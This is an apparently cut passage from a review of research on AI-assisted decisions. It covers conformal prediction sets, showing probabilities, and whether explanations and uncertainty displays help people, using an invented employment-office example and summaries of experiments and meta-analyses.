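The coaching rule needs one reliable probability. Many decisions involve more possible outcomes, such as dozens of diagnoses, and Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Conformal prediction*, which Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, has the more modest aim of producing a *prediction set*, a list of possible outcomes built to contain the true one at a chosen average rate, called the *coverage*.

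Suppose the office wants to know whether a jobseeker will find work within 3 months, between 3 and 12 months, or later. The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, works as follows for 80% coverage:

1. Take nine past jobseekers whose outcomes are known and whose records played no part in training the model.
2. For each, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the outcome that actually happened. If the model gave it 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model thought the true outcome unlikely.
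3. Sort the scores: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80.
4. Multiply the number of scores plus one by the coverage, rounding up if necessary: (9 + 1) × 0.80 = 8. The eighth score is 0.60.
5. For a new jobseeker, keep every outcome that would have a score of 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

The model gives Ana a probability of 0.10 of finding work within 3 months, 0.45 between 3 and 12 months, and 0.45 later. Her set contains the last two periods. Another jobseeker, Tom, has probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so his set contains only work within 3 months. A larger set indicates the model is less certain.

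The method works because, if a new jobseeker comes from the same population as the nine, that person's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. In eight of those ten positions, the score is no higher than the eighth calibration score, so the set contains the true outcome. This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, so a poor model can reach the same coverage, but its sets will usually be larger and less useful.

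For 90% coverage, the office would take the ninth score, 0.80, and keep every outcome with a probability of at least 0.20. For 95% coverage, it would need a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the method would have to list all three outcomes for everyone. The simple version can also produce an empty set. At 80% coverage, it keeps only outcomes with a probability of at least 0.40, so it would list none for someone with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30.

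### Why the guarantee is not a promise about Ana

The 80% is an average over all jobseekers, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give a hypothetical example in which 95% of a skin clinic's patients are white and 5% are black. A method with 90% coverage overall could cover 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the black patients. In their test on images of seven skin conditions, the sets met the overall target but included the correct diagnosis too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles. An office can calibrate each group separately if it has enough past cases from each.

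The 80% is also an average over possible choices of the nine calibration cases, so an office that calibrates once and uses the result for years could have lower coverage throughout. If the scores have no ties, nine calibration cases have about a one-in-five chance of giving a true coverage below 70%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, using images of nine types of colon tissue. With a target of 90% and ten calibration images, 19% of calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, shortfalls that large disappeared.

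Both averages rely on new cases resembling the calibration cases. If a factory closes and 300 welders register in one month, the nine old scores may no longer be a fair comparison. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue slides from three clinics and tested it on slides from two others, where coverage fell below the guaranteed level. Coverage also fell short when they changed only the proportion of slides that contained tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage there. Recalibrating would be harder for an employment office, which has to wait a year to learn who stayed unemployed that long.

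Even when the guarantee holds, the set may be uninformative. Mehrtens and colleagues warn that sets have little practical value when there are few possible outcomes, since a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" does not help a doctor. Ana's set contains one outcome in which she finds work within the year and one in which she does not, so the office could not use it to predict which would happen. It could decide by comparing her probability of 0.45 with a threshold of 0.25.

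### Do prediction sets help people?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this in a preregistered randomised trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They recruited 450 people online and assigned each person one of three tasks. The first was to name an everyday object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing from 20 labels. The second was to pick the emotion in a Reddit comment from 10 labels, and the third was to classify a name in a Wikipedia sentence using 20 labels. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of set were matched for coverage, so the main difference was that the conformal sets varied in size and were smaller on average.

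| Task | Model's top answer correct | Average size of conformal set | Gain over three fixed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

The last column gives the difference in people's accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. All three effects are medium-sized by convention and were statistically significant. On the emotions task, for example, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three fixed answers. People were also more accurate with conformal sets than with no help in every task, but the sets did not consistently make them faster.

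Much of the benefit seems to have come from sets with a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotions task with sets that averaged 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. For sets of the same size, people did about equally well in both versions, but the version with larger sets on average had fewer single-answer sets. It is therefore hard to tell how much people gained from seeing the model's uncertainty and how much from having fewer wrong answers to choose from. The trial also had no group that saw only the model's top answer with a calibrated probability, which is the alternative an office would most want to compare with answer sets.

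The conformal sets produced synergy only on the objects task, where people already beat the model without help and did better still with the sets. On the other two tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than people using the sets were. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial, unlike the employment counsellors Wan and colleagues studied.

### Choosing within a set

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so it leaves open how to choose among them. Ana's set, which contains "between 3 and 12 months" and "later", can lead three sensible caseworkers to different decisions. Suppose they see only the set, and that in this office 20% of jobseekers usually find work within 3 months, 60% between 3 and 12 months, and 20% later.

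- The first caseworker treats both outcomes in the set as equally likely. That puts Ana's risk of long-term unemployment at 0.50, so she gets coaching.
- The second starts from the office's usual rates. Of the two outcomes in the set, "later" accounts for 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and multiplying by the 80% coverage gives a risk of 0.20. Ana gets no coaching.
- The third plans for the worst outcome in the set, which would cost €4,000, and coaches her.

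Hullman and colleagues describe versions of all three strategies. They also cite a study in which some people chose an answer first and then checked whether the set contained it, while others used the set to narrow their options before looking closely. A calibrated probability avoids this ambiguity, at least for someone with no extra information, because they can work out the best action from it if they know how bad each kind of error would be.

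The trial by Cresswell and colleagues does not resolve this objection, because its participants only had to name the right label and every mistake counted equally. They never had to weigh a likely outcome against a disastrous one. The trial does show that people can benefit from sets without a theory of how to use them. Hullman and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a set may save effort by shortening a long list of possibilities. That makes sets more attractive for a doctor facing hundreds of diagnoses than for Ana's caseworker.

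Other researchers have tried to supply the missing rule. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that planning for the worst outcome in the set is the best strategy for a certain kind of cautious decision-maker, one who wants a loss limit that holds in all but a small share α of cases. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, reply that this ignores disasters outside the set. For each action, they calculate

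worst expected loss = ℓ_in + α × max(0, ℓ_out − ℓ_in)

where ℓ_in is the largest loss the action could lead to if the true outcome is in the set, ℓ_out is the largest if it is not, and α is the permitted miss rate. The decision-maker picks the action with the lowest result.

Tom's set contains only work within 3 months. Not coaching him has an ℓ_in of €0 and an ℓ_out of €4,000, so with α at 0.20 the result is €800. Coaching costs €1,000 either way, so the office doesn't coach him. If long-term unemployment cost €6,000, the figure for not coaching would be €1,200 and the office would coach him, although under the rule based only on outcomes in the set it still would not. This extra caution could waste money, because the model gives Tom only a 0.05 chance of long-term unemployment. If that probability is reliable, not coaching him has an expected loss of €300, which is less than the €1,000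 cost of coaching.

Wang and Dobriban derive their formula by assuming that coverage holds for each individual, which they acknowledge is generally impossible to guarantee. They apply the formula to ordinary sets and report fewer critical mistakes on medical diagnosis tasks than with the in-set rule. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the worst-case approach to actions that change the outcome, using a separate set for each action. Ana would have one set for her outcome with coaching and another for her outcome without it.

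The rate of rare, severe errors remains hard to estimate because there are so few cases to learn from. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests whether the evidence supports a limit on severe mistakes in three medical-imaging settings. It could certify a 5% limit in two of them and a 1% limit in none. A 1% limit is hard to certify partly because a hospital needs about 300 severe cases without a single error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The paper's method needs more because it tests several claims at once.

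### Showing people the probability

If a set leaves out the figure a caseworker needs, the office could show her the probability. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested such displays without explaining the prediction. In a preregistered experiment, 445 people judged whether someone had a high income, was a good credit risk or would pass a course. Some had no help, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with its uncertainty.

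Seeing the prediction made people much more accurate. Seeing its uncertainty as well made them slightly more accurate still, though this gain only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and their confidence tracked their accuracy more closely. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty, and 2 of the 150 who saw only the prediction, outperformed the model. A second experiment, with 600 people, compared a single probability with a range of probabilities, and a needle with a dot plot, and found no meaningful differences in accuracy.

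These displays were probably better than an office could produce, because Marusich and colleagues used the true answers to make sure that the uncertainty was informative. They state that the procedure is not meant for real use, where nobody knows the answer yet. Their result suggests that good uncertainty information helps a little, but it is not evidence that an ordinary model's probabilities would.

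The format used to show uncertainty may matter more when there are several options and the model's first choice is wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people choose replies to customer emails from a list ranked by an AI system. One group saw decimal numbers beside the options and the other saw traffic lights. The correct reply was ranked second in two emails. In one, the top two options had scores of 0.50 and 0.24, shown as yellow and red lights. Of the people who saw numbers, 51 of 53 chose correctly, compared with 43 of 51 who saw lights, perhaps because the red light discouraged people from choosing the right answer. In the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time, 45 of the 51 people who saw lights chose correctly, compared with 35 of the 53 who saw numbers.

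Two emails are too few to favour either format, and Markus and colleagues had no group that saw the ranking alone. But in a case like the second email, a designer can show two yellow lights, which make people look again at both options, or the numbers 0.57 and 0.43, which give people a reason to pick the first.

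## Do people decide better with an explanation than with the prediction alone?

On average, adding an explanation to a prediction improves people's decisions very little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories and every answer was right or wrong. People who saw predictions with explanations did clearly better than people who had no help, but barely better than people who saw the predictions alone.

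Haag reports these gains as standardised differences, measured against the typical spread between people, as in the trial of prediction sets. If about two thirds of an office's caseworkers scored within 10 percentage points of the average, a standardised difference of 0.52 would be a gain of 5.2 points. The difference can also be expressed as how often a randomly chosen person with explanations is more accurate than a randomly chosen person without them.

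| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval | Gain in this office | Person with explanations is more accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained prediction against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points | 64 times in 100 |
| Explained prediction against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points | 53 times in 100 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 points | 51 times in 100 |

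The last column assumes that accuracy follows a bell curve. If explanations made no difference at all, the figure would be 50.

The 0.52 combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it can't be used as evidence that explanations help. The 0.09 measures only what the explanation adds, and it may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking at problems such as unclear random assignment and the removal of participants after the experiment. The gain was 0.28 in the four studies with a high risk, 0.11 in the twelve that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in the seventeen with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The low-risk studies are still consistent with a gain of up to 0.14, so they do not show that explanations are useless.

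When Haag removed five outlying results, the average effect stayed at 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared, so the near-zero average is mostly not the result of large benefits in some studies cancelling out large harms in others. The type of explanation also made little difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. If an attribution chart does not help an office's caseworkers, the office therefore has little reason to expect that switching to counterfactuals will.

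Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether an explanation also saves time, teaches a caseworker something she can use in later cases, or helps Ana find a mistake in her file.

### Better than the person, worse than the model

An office also needs to know whether a caseworker with a model's help does better than the model would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the model alone and the two together. On the same standardised scale, the combination beat the person alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone (interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the invented employment office, the scores also helped caseworkers, but the model alone did better than caseworkers with the scores.

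Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Whether the person or the model was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the model by 0.54 where the model was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team that used the same interface on different tasks, with a model that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model's help, which was still less accurate than the model alone. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule a model. They did not test this idea, but it fits both results. It is discouraging for employment offices, because predicting long-term unemployment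 is probably more like spotting fake reviews than identifying birds.

### Learning from outcomes

In most of these experiments, people never found out whether their answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis included *outcome feedback*, which means telling people the correct answer after each case. They compared synergy in experiments with and without it. A positive number means synergy.

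| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

In experiments with explanations but no feedback, the person and model together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. In experiments with both explanations and feedback, the estimated difference was positive, but its uncertainty interval included zero, so the experiments do not establish that working together improved on the better of the two. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

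Feedback and explanations might plausibly work better together. Suppose a caseworker learns that the model was wrong about four of the last five welders, and that each time the explanation gave most weight to the person's trade. When the next welder's explanation looks the same, she has grounds to overrule the score. Five explanations without feedback would have taught her nothing about when to distrust them, and if she had known only that the model made four mistakes, she might not have noticed what they had in common.

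The evidence for this is correlational, because none of the 74 papers reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks or recruit more capable participants, which could produce the higher synergy. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 of their additional models, but they could not adjust for unrecorded features. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback.

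*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to testing feedback directly, but it does not test explanations. Participants talked with an assistant whose advice was helpful, mixed or unhelpful. When they received feedback after each conversation, they came to rely on the assistant according to its record. In a second experiment without feedback, reliance neither followed the assistant's record nor changed over time. The procedures were otherwise identical, but the researchers recruited participants for the two experiments separately, so the comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would give.

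An employment office would find it hard to give caseworkers feedback because the outcome of a case isn't known for a year. The office could instead let them practise on several hundred old files, showing them the score and explanation first and then the outcome. None of the studies that Berger and colleagues reviewed tested whether such practice would carry over to new cases.

### When an error becomes cheap to spot

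An explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking a prediction easier than doing the task from scratch. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested the correct one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI system's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

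A participant could accept the suggestion, solve the maze alone, or check the highlighted route for walls. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. A highlighted route should make little difference in a small maze, where solving it alone takes hardly more effort than checking the route, but it saves a lot of work in a large maze.

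The results mostly fitted this account. Highlighting the route did not measurably reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes. In 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The benefit disappeared when the explanation gave the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), because following the words through the maze was laborious. In a small exploratory test, the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

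A highlighted route through a maze helps because people can use it to check the AI system's answer. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, even if the system found the exit in some other way. This kind of explanation can therefore be useful without showing how the system reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone only when they let people verify the answer, which they rarely do.

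Ana's attribution could easily reveal some errors, though it cannot prove that her risk is 0.45. If it lists a missing vocational qualification and Ana's certificate is on the desk, the caseworker can see at once that the model used a wrong record. If the record is right, the caseworker still cannot tell whether the model gives it the right weight. Attributions should therefore be more useful for finding bad data than bad reasoning, at least for someone who has the person in front of her.

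Written explanations can also help readers find errors in reasoning if the readers have everything they need to check the explanations. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The model answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The 20 students who saw only its answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while the 20 who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5% right.

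These students accepted more of the model's right answers than the group without explanations (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%). A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text, which a caseworker cannot do with a forecast. But this may not be the whole reason for the gain, since explanations written by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%, and that increase was not significant. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. That group was more accurate than the model alone (60%), but Cohen and colleagues had no group working without the model, so they could not establish whether people and the model did better together than either did alone.

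### When an explanation only persuades

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. They asked 27 master's students to choose the panel that completed a pattern of shapes. The students first gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could change their answer after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few sentences from a language model or a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the model's answer.

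| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People answered more accurately once they saw the prediction, though their confidence did not rise. The explanation then made them more confident without improving their accuracy. It also did not help them catch the model's errors. Where the model was wrong, 33.7% of answers were right both before and after people saw the explanation. With only 27 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest gain, but Cohen and colleagues also found no significant gain in a separate experiment with 100 students.

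Higher confidence can be harmful even if accuracy stays the same. A caseworker who is surer of her decision has less reason to phone Ana's last employer or ask a colleague for a second opinion. Someone who later reviews the decision may mistake her confidence for evidence that she checked it.

Persuasion can even produce a gain in accuracy without better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from a model that combines several types of data. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they corrected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How much a change like this helps depends on how often the model is right. Taking the figures at face value:

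| Model's accuracy | People's accuracy without explanations | People's accuracy with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 63.9% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 56.2% |
| 20% | 46.0% | 45.1% |

In the first row, for example, people without explanations get 0.8 × 69.9 + 0.2 × 40.0 = 63.9% of cases right, and people with explanations get 67.2%. The gain comes from agreeing more often with a model that is usually right, and it becomes a small loss if the model is usually wrong. A manager who saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that explanations had taught the caseworkers to spot errors.

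In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue against judging reliance by how often people agree with a model. They reviewed 22 studies that distinguished overreliance from underreliance by measuring how people responded to right and wrong advice. Interventions, including explanations, made reliance more appropriate in seven studies, made it less appropriate in five and had no explicit effect in six.

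*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by one of three styles of explanation written by a language model. None of the styles changed the accuracy of people's decisions. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The style meant to be most persuasive seemed to have less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Removing persuasive language from explanations would therefore not be enough to prevent overreliance.

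Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to find out why explanations persuade. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could revise their first answers after seeing a model's answer, and about half also saw SHAP attributions. The researchers altered some of the model's inputs so that it was right only half the time, no better than chance. Nobody received feedback. On average, participants changed 1 right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones.

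People who saw attributions found the model somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and people who held either belief tended to follow more wrong advice. Once these beliefs were accounted for, people who found the model more transparent tended to follow less wrong advice, but this tendency was weaker than the harmful one linked to the beliefs.

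This account is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned who saw attributions, but they only measured people's beliefs about the model, using a questionnaire at the end. Someone who had followed the model several times might have called it competent afterwards to justify doing so. The direct link between seeing attributions and following wrong advice was also weak, with a correlation of 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

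People often barely read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. In one round, they hid an instruction in an explanation, and 87% of participants missed it, even though all had passed an ordinary attention check. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

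They may have had good reason to hurry. The hidden instruction came in an easy case where the model's suggestion matched everyone's first answer, and people generally spent about half as long on a suggestion that matched their own. Those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people may look closely only when they expect to learn something. That fits the maze experiments, and it means that an explanation is least likely to reveal an error that the caseworker and the model share.

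If the problem is that advice sways people, an office could have a person and a model judge each case independently, with another person breaking the tie when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found this procedure more accurate than giving people explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers. It also takes more of people's time, because the tie-breaker has to look at every disputed case.

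### Could an ideal participant have done better?

In many experiments in this field, researchers blame participants for mistakes they could not have avoided. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) reviews 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants, in at least one version of the experiment, enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision.

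They illustrate the problem with an invented experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see a model's prediction of whether each flight will be late, and they know that the model is right 80% of the time and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. They also see a confidence figure, but the instructions don't clearly explain what it means, and nobody tells them how many flights run late.

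A simplified version without the confidence figure shows why it matters that participants aren't told how often flights run late. Suppose the model is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 50 in 100 flights run late, the model flags 40 late flights and 10 punctual ones, so a flagged flight has an 80% chance (40 in 50) of being late. If only 10 in 100 run late, it flags 8 late flights and 18 punctual ones, so a flagged flight has a 31% chance (8 in 26) of being late. The best decision is to avoid flagged flights in the first case and book them in the second. Participants cannot tell which case they are in, so researchers cannot fairly call it bias when participants follow the model and turn out to be wrong.

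How researchers pay participants causes a similar problem. In 25 of the 39 studies, they judged answers by a different rule from the one they used for payment, and 14 studies paid everyone a flat rate. The maze experiments showed that a larger reward for correct answers reduces overreliance, so a flat rate could make people look more careless than they would be at work. But caseworkers with a heavy workload and a tight deadline might be more careless than well-paid volunteers.

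A figure meant to inform participants can mislead them. In the three-stage experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people read that the AI system had been right about 76% of the time. That figure combined the results of two models, which had solved 87.9% and 62.5% of their test puzzles. Someone who trusted the weaker model's answers 76% of the time would have trusted it too often, but in line with the instructions.

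Despite these criticisms, Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that one display led to more accurate decisions than another. Haag's 0.09 is therefore still an estimate of how much explanations helped in those experiments, compared with predictions alone, but we can't tell from it why they helped so little. Participants may have ignored useful information, or the explanations may have given them almost nothing beyond the prediction. An office would train its caseworkers in the first case and change or drop the explanation in the second.

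To tell these apart, researchers would have to calculate how well an ideal participant could do with the prediction alone and with the explanation added. In an employment office, for example, they would tell caseworkers the average risk, what coaching costs and what loss it would prevent. They would then judge each decision by what the caseworker could have known at the time, not by whether the jobseeker later found work.

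## What changes when explanation and uncertainty are shown together?

Ana's caseworker has forty files and can't examine them all closely. She could use uncertainty to decide which files to examine, and explanations to decide what to look for in them. Suppose Ana's score is 0.45, with a range from 0.30 to 0.60, and the office labels people high-risk above 0.40. The range crosses the cut-off, so the label may be wrong and the file is worth a second look. A score of 0.80 with a range from 0.70 to 0.90 would not need one. The caseworker could then use the attribution to choose which entries in Ana's file to check first, such as the missing qualification.

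The opposite worry is that an explanation makes a doubtful prediction look reliable. An attribution chart looks equally precise whether the model learned from 5,000 people like Ana or from five. Förster and colleagues warn that ignoring uncertainty may create "an illusion of certainty". Some evidence supports this. When Cohen and colleagues tested students on visual puzzles, the students became more confident after reading explanations, but no more accurate. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* suggests that when explanations made people follow the model more often, much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong.

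### Two experiments that disagree

Researchers need four groups to separate the effects of explanations and uncertainty: one that sees only the prediction, one that sees the prediction with an explanation, one that sees the prediction with its uncertainty, and one that sees all three. Schauer and Schnurr (2025), in *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification*, used this design for an online credit-scoring task. Participants rated each applicant's credit as poor, standard or good based on six facts, such as income and outstanding debt. The model was correct about 71% of the time.

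Schauer and Schnurr planned for 600 participants, 150 in each group. The explanations were SHAP charts. The certainty scores came from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. Participants classified applicants without help, then with help, then without help again. Only the group that saw both explanations and certainty scores became significantly more accurate. That group also trusted the system more. Schauer and Schnurr also report positive spillover effects, which presumably means better decisions once the help was gone.

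If only the combination of explanations and uncertainty produces a significant gain, that doesn't establish that the two reinforce each other. Suppose explanations alone add 2 percentage points to accuracy, certainty scores alone add 3, and the two together add 5. If an experiment can detect only gains of 4 points or more, only the combination will be significant, even though each part adds the same amount as it would alone. Schauer and Schnurr chose group sizes that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.25. They would usually have missed a gain of 0.09, Haag's average for adding an explanation to a prediction.

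Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, concluded that showing uncertainty was enough to improve accuracy and that explanations added understanding. They asked 112 people to judge whether someone earned more than $100,000. Participants answered, saw information from the model and could then change their answer. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw its probability, a third saw both plus figures on how well the model recognised each income class, and a fourth saw all of this plus SHAP charts.

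The model was right in 75% of the cases that Papantonis and Belle chose. All three groups that saw a probability ended up significantly more accurate than the model, while the group that saw only the prediction did not. Adding SHAP charts brought no further gain. But the evidence that showing uncertainty helps is mixed. People who saw only the prediction did improve significantly on their own first answers, whereas the two groups with the most information did not, perhaps because they started out more accurate. Only the group that saw just the prediction and its probability significantly beat both the model and its own first answers.

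The gain in understanding was larger. In a test at the end, 64.3% of the people who had seen SHAP charts could pick the input that mattered most for a particular person, while nobody in the other three groups could. The SHAP group was also better at predicting the model's output and at choosing changes that would alter it. But it was no better at spotting wrong predictions, which is what a caseworker most needs to do.

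Two details make the 64.3% less impressive. It comes from a single multiple-choice question, which probably had a tempting wrong option, since some of the other participants should have guessed the right answer. Papantonis and Belle also kept people in the SHAP group only if they passed a short quiz on reading the charts, which removed those most likely to do badly.

### What could account for the difference

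Sample size may explain much of the disagreement. Papantonis and Belle had about 28 people per group, so they could easily have missed a gain from explanations that would be detectable in groups of 150. They also had no group that saw explanations without uncertainty, so their experiment can measure what explanations add to a probability but not what they do alone.

The overall gain in accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Papantonis and Belle used equal numbers of cases from each combination of high and low confidence in the person and the model. Accuracy rose mainly when the person was unsure and the model was confident, and these were a quarter of the cases. If help adds 12 percentage points in those cases and nothing in the others, overall accuracy rises by 3 points. In an office where only one case in twenty is like that, the same help adds 0.6 points.

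Knowing that a model is unsure about a case helps people only if they can judge that case better than the model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the model's help did not improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases where the model had low confidence. If the same is true of credit scoring, a certainty score alone would not help people judge the applicants the model is unsure about, while a SHAP chart might give them more information to use. That would fit Schauer and Schnurr's result, but neither experiment tested it.

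Older experiments mostly support showing uncertainty alone. Papantonis and Belle report that Zhang and colleagues (2020) found a model's confidence more effective than explanations at improving accuracy. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations brought no further improvement once people could see the model's confidence. Schauer and Schnurr's experiment therefore justifies testing the combination, but not yet assuming that it works.

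### When an explanation weakens the warning

In Papantonis and Belle's study, when both the person and the model were confident, people's accuracy fell slightly after they saw the model's help. The fall was statistically significant only in the group with SHAP charts. Papantonis and Belle suggest that seeing an explanation together with a high probability led people to rely on the model too much.

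In other cases, the charts may have protected people from a misleading statistic. The figures for each income class were *recall*, the share of people in that class whom the model correctly identifies. Recall was 91% for low earners and much lower for high earners. When people were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw these figures switched to a low-income prediction in 89% of cases, compared with 60% for those who saw only the probability. They switched to a high-income prediction in 41% of cases, compared with 57% for the probability-only group.

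That may have been the wrong lesson, because a model that predicts a high income only in obvious cases will miss many high earners (low recall), but its few high-income predictions may nearly always be right. People with SHAP charts seem to have disregarded the low recall when they were unsure, and when they switched to a high-income prediction, they were right 80% of the time. An office that publishes error rates should therefore also show how often each predicted label is right.

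The effect of an explanation may also depend on the reader. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments on loan approval and hiring, with 242 participants. Everyone saw the model's confidence. Some also saw an attribution for the case, and others saw a more general account of the model, such as its rules. When the model was right, people were more accurate with attributions.

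When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, the effect of the explanation depended on whether people said they enjoyed effortful thinking. Among those who did not particularly enjoy it, 28% copied the model's mistake with the general account and 11% with the attribution. Among those who did, 17% copied it with the general account and about 24% with the attribution. Perhaps the more analytical readers found reasons in the attribution to believe a prediction they should have doubted because of its low confidence.

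These percentages are shaky because they rest on 133 decisions and the difference between the two kinds of reader barely reached significance (p = 0.041). Cau and Spano's statistical model also implies much more copying in the hiring task, about 81% and 62% for the less analytical readers. An office has reason to check whether attributions undo its low-confidence warnings, but it should not sort its caseworkers by personality on this evidence.

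### Spacecraft, diagnoses and nursing shifts

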